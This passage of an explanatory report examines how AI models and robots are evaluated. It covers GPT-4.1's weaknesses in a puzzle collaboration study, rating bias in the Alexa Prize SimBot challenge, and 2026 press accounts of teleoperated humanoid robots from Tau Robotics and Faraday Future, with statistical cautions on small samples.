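The second row shows the most important difference. Clark and Krych's Lego pairs compensated for a hidden view by talking more, and stayed almost as accurate. People working with GPT-4.1 didn't compensate and got more puzzles wrong. The logs contain a possible explanation. One person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece instead of asking what the grid looked like. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because their questions achieved nothing.

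The number of repairs can fall because partners have come to understand each other, as the theory predicts, or because one of them has given up. An engineer who counts repairs can't tell these cases apart without also checking the success rate.

The model also failed to carry corrections over from one puzzle to the next. A person told it to turn a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle it placed the same piece the wrong way round, so the person had to repeat the correction. As Helper, it kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

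People adapted more than the model did. GPT-4.1 needed a number for each piece to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Human Helpers, who couldn't see the numbers anywhere else, began to write things like "put ID0 on 0,0". Some asked the model for a list, and others tried to remember the numbers from one puzzle to the next. Using numbers kept messages short, but people had to remember them. A household robot that said "object 12" might also lead Ana to refer to objects by number.

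With ten people per group, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. The lack of human pairs is a larger problem. The earlier experiments mostly used speech, and people typing to each other in this interface might also have asked fewer questions when they couldn't see the grid. Zeng and colleagues avoided that problem in their basket game by testing people and models in every combination. GPT-5.2 labelled the questions and repairs, so labelling errors could also have affected the counts. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so its scores are less useful for judging newer models than running the benchmark on them would be.

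### Ratings from people at home

In 2022 and 2023, Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge tested embodied agents with Alexa customers, who could quit whenever they liked, unlike laboratory participants who are paid to finish. University teams built agents that controlled a robot in a simulated world. Customers whose Alexa devices had screens talked the robot through game-like missions and could then rate it from 1 to 5.

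Such ratings come from ordinary homes and voices, with whatever noise is in the room, but not everyone leaves one. Suppose 100 people start a mission. Sixty finish it and rate the robot 4.2 on average. Forty quit, and only ten of them leave a rating, averaging 2.0. The published average would be 3.9. If all forty quitters had left ratings averaging 2.0, it would be 3.3. Two teams' ratings are comparable only if customers are assigned to their agents at random and quit about equally often. A rating of 3.9 also has no baseline, since nobody rates how pleasant the mission would have been with a friend, and it doesn't show whether the person disliked the robot's speech, its mistakes or the game.

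### Robots in homes and streets in 2026

Customers now pay for robots to work in their homes, though people often operate the robots. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began renting out humanoid cleaners in July 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026), a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, using robots that cost $50,000 each to make.

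The most useful account comes from a reporter at MIT Technology Review, who booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the article. A company that doesn't know it is hosting a reviewer can't choose its best operator for the job, so this is closer to a fair test than a demonstration, though it covers only two visits to one home.

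The other robot in the news is the Futurist, an $89,000 humanoid from Faraday Future. *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it met visitors in a Brooklyn park in October under remote human control while developers collected data. In December, a reporter for the news agency AFP watched it on Fifth Avenue (*Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, Japan Today).

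| | What reporters found | What the company claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tau's cleaner | On the first visit it struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, but it left taps dripping and knocked things over. It was thorough but slow. | It can vacuum and mop without human help. Heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment on the first visit. |
| The Futurist | It walked along a crowded pavement without hitting anyone, stood silently in front of a hot dog seller and attempted to answer questions. | It speaks 30 to 40 languages and suits work as a parenting aide or at a hotel desk. About a dozen full-sized robots have been sold. |

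To make a bed or fold laundry, Tau's remote pilot performs the motions and sensors transmit them to the robot. A tidy bed then shows that the body and the connection are good enough, but it is no evidence that a program could do the job. The AFP story does not mention whether anyone was steering the Futurist on Fifth Avenue, so its successful walk isn't evidence for or against its AI. If Ana hired a piloted robot and it responded correctly to "pass me the other one", it might be the pilot who understood her.

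Piloted visits give companies data from real, cluttered homes, which laboratory recordings lack, and Tau uses the data from its visits to train later models. To test those models, the company would need to log which minutes the pilot controlled and how often the pilot stepped in, then compare visits with and without a pilot in similar homes. Without such a log, a customer's rating reflects the pilot and the program together.

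By November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. When an event has not occurred in *N* independent attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*N*. So even if none of 200 visits had caused a serious accident, the rate could be as high as 1.5% per visit, or about one accident every 15 months for a household with weekly cleanings. And since people piloted the robot on those visits, the count would have to restart once it worked alone.
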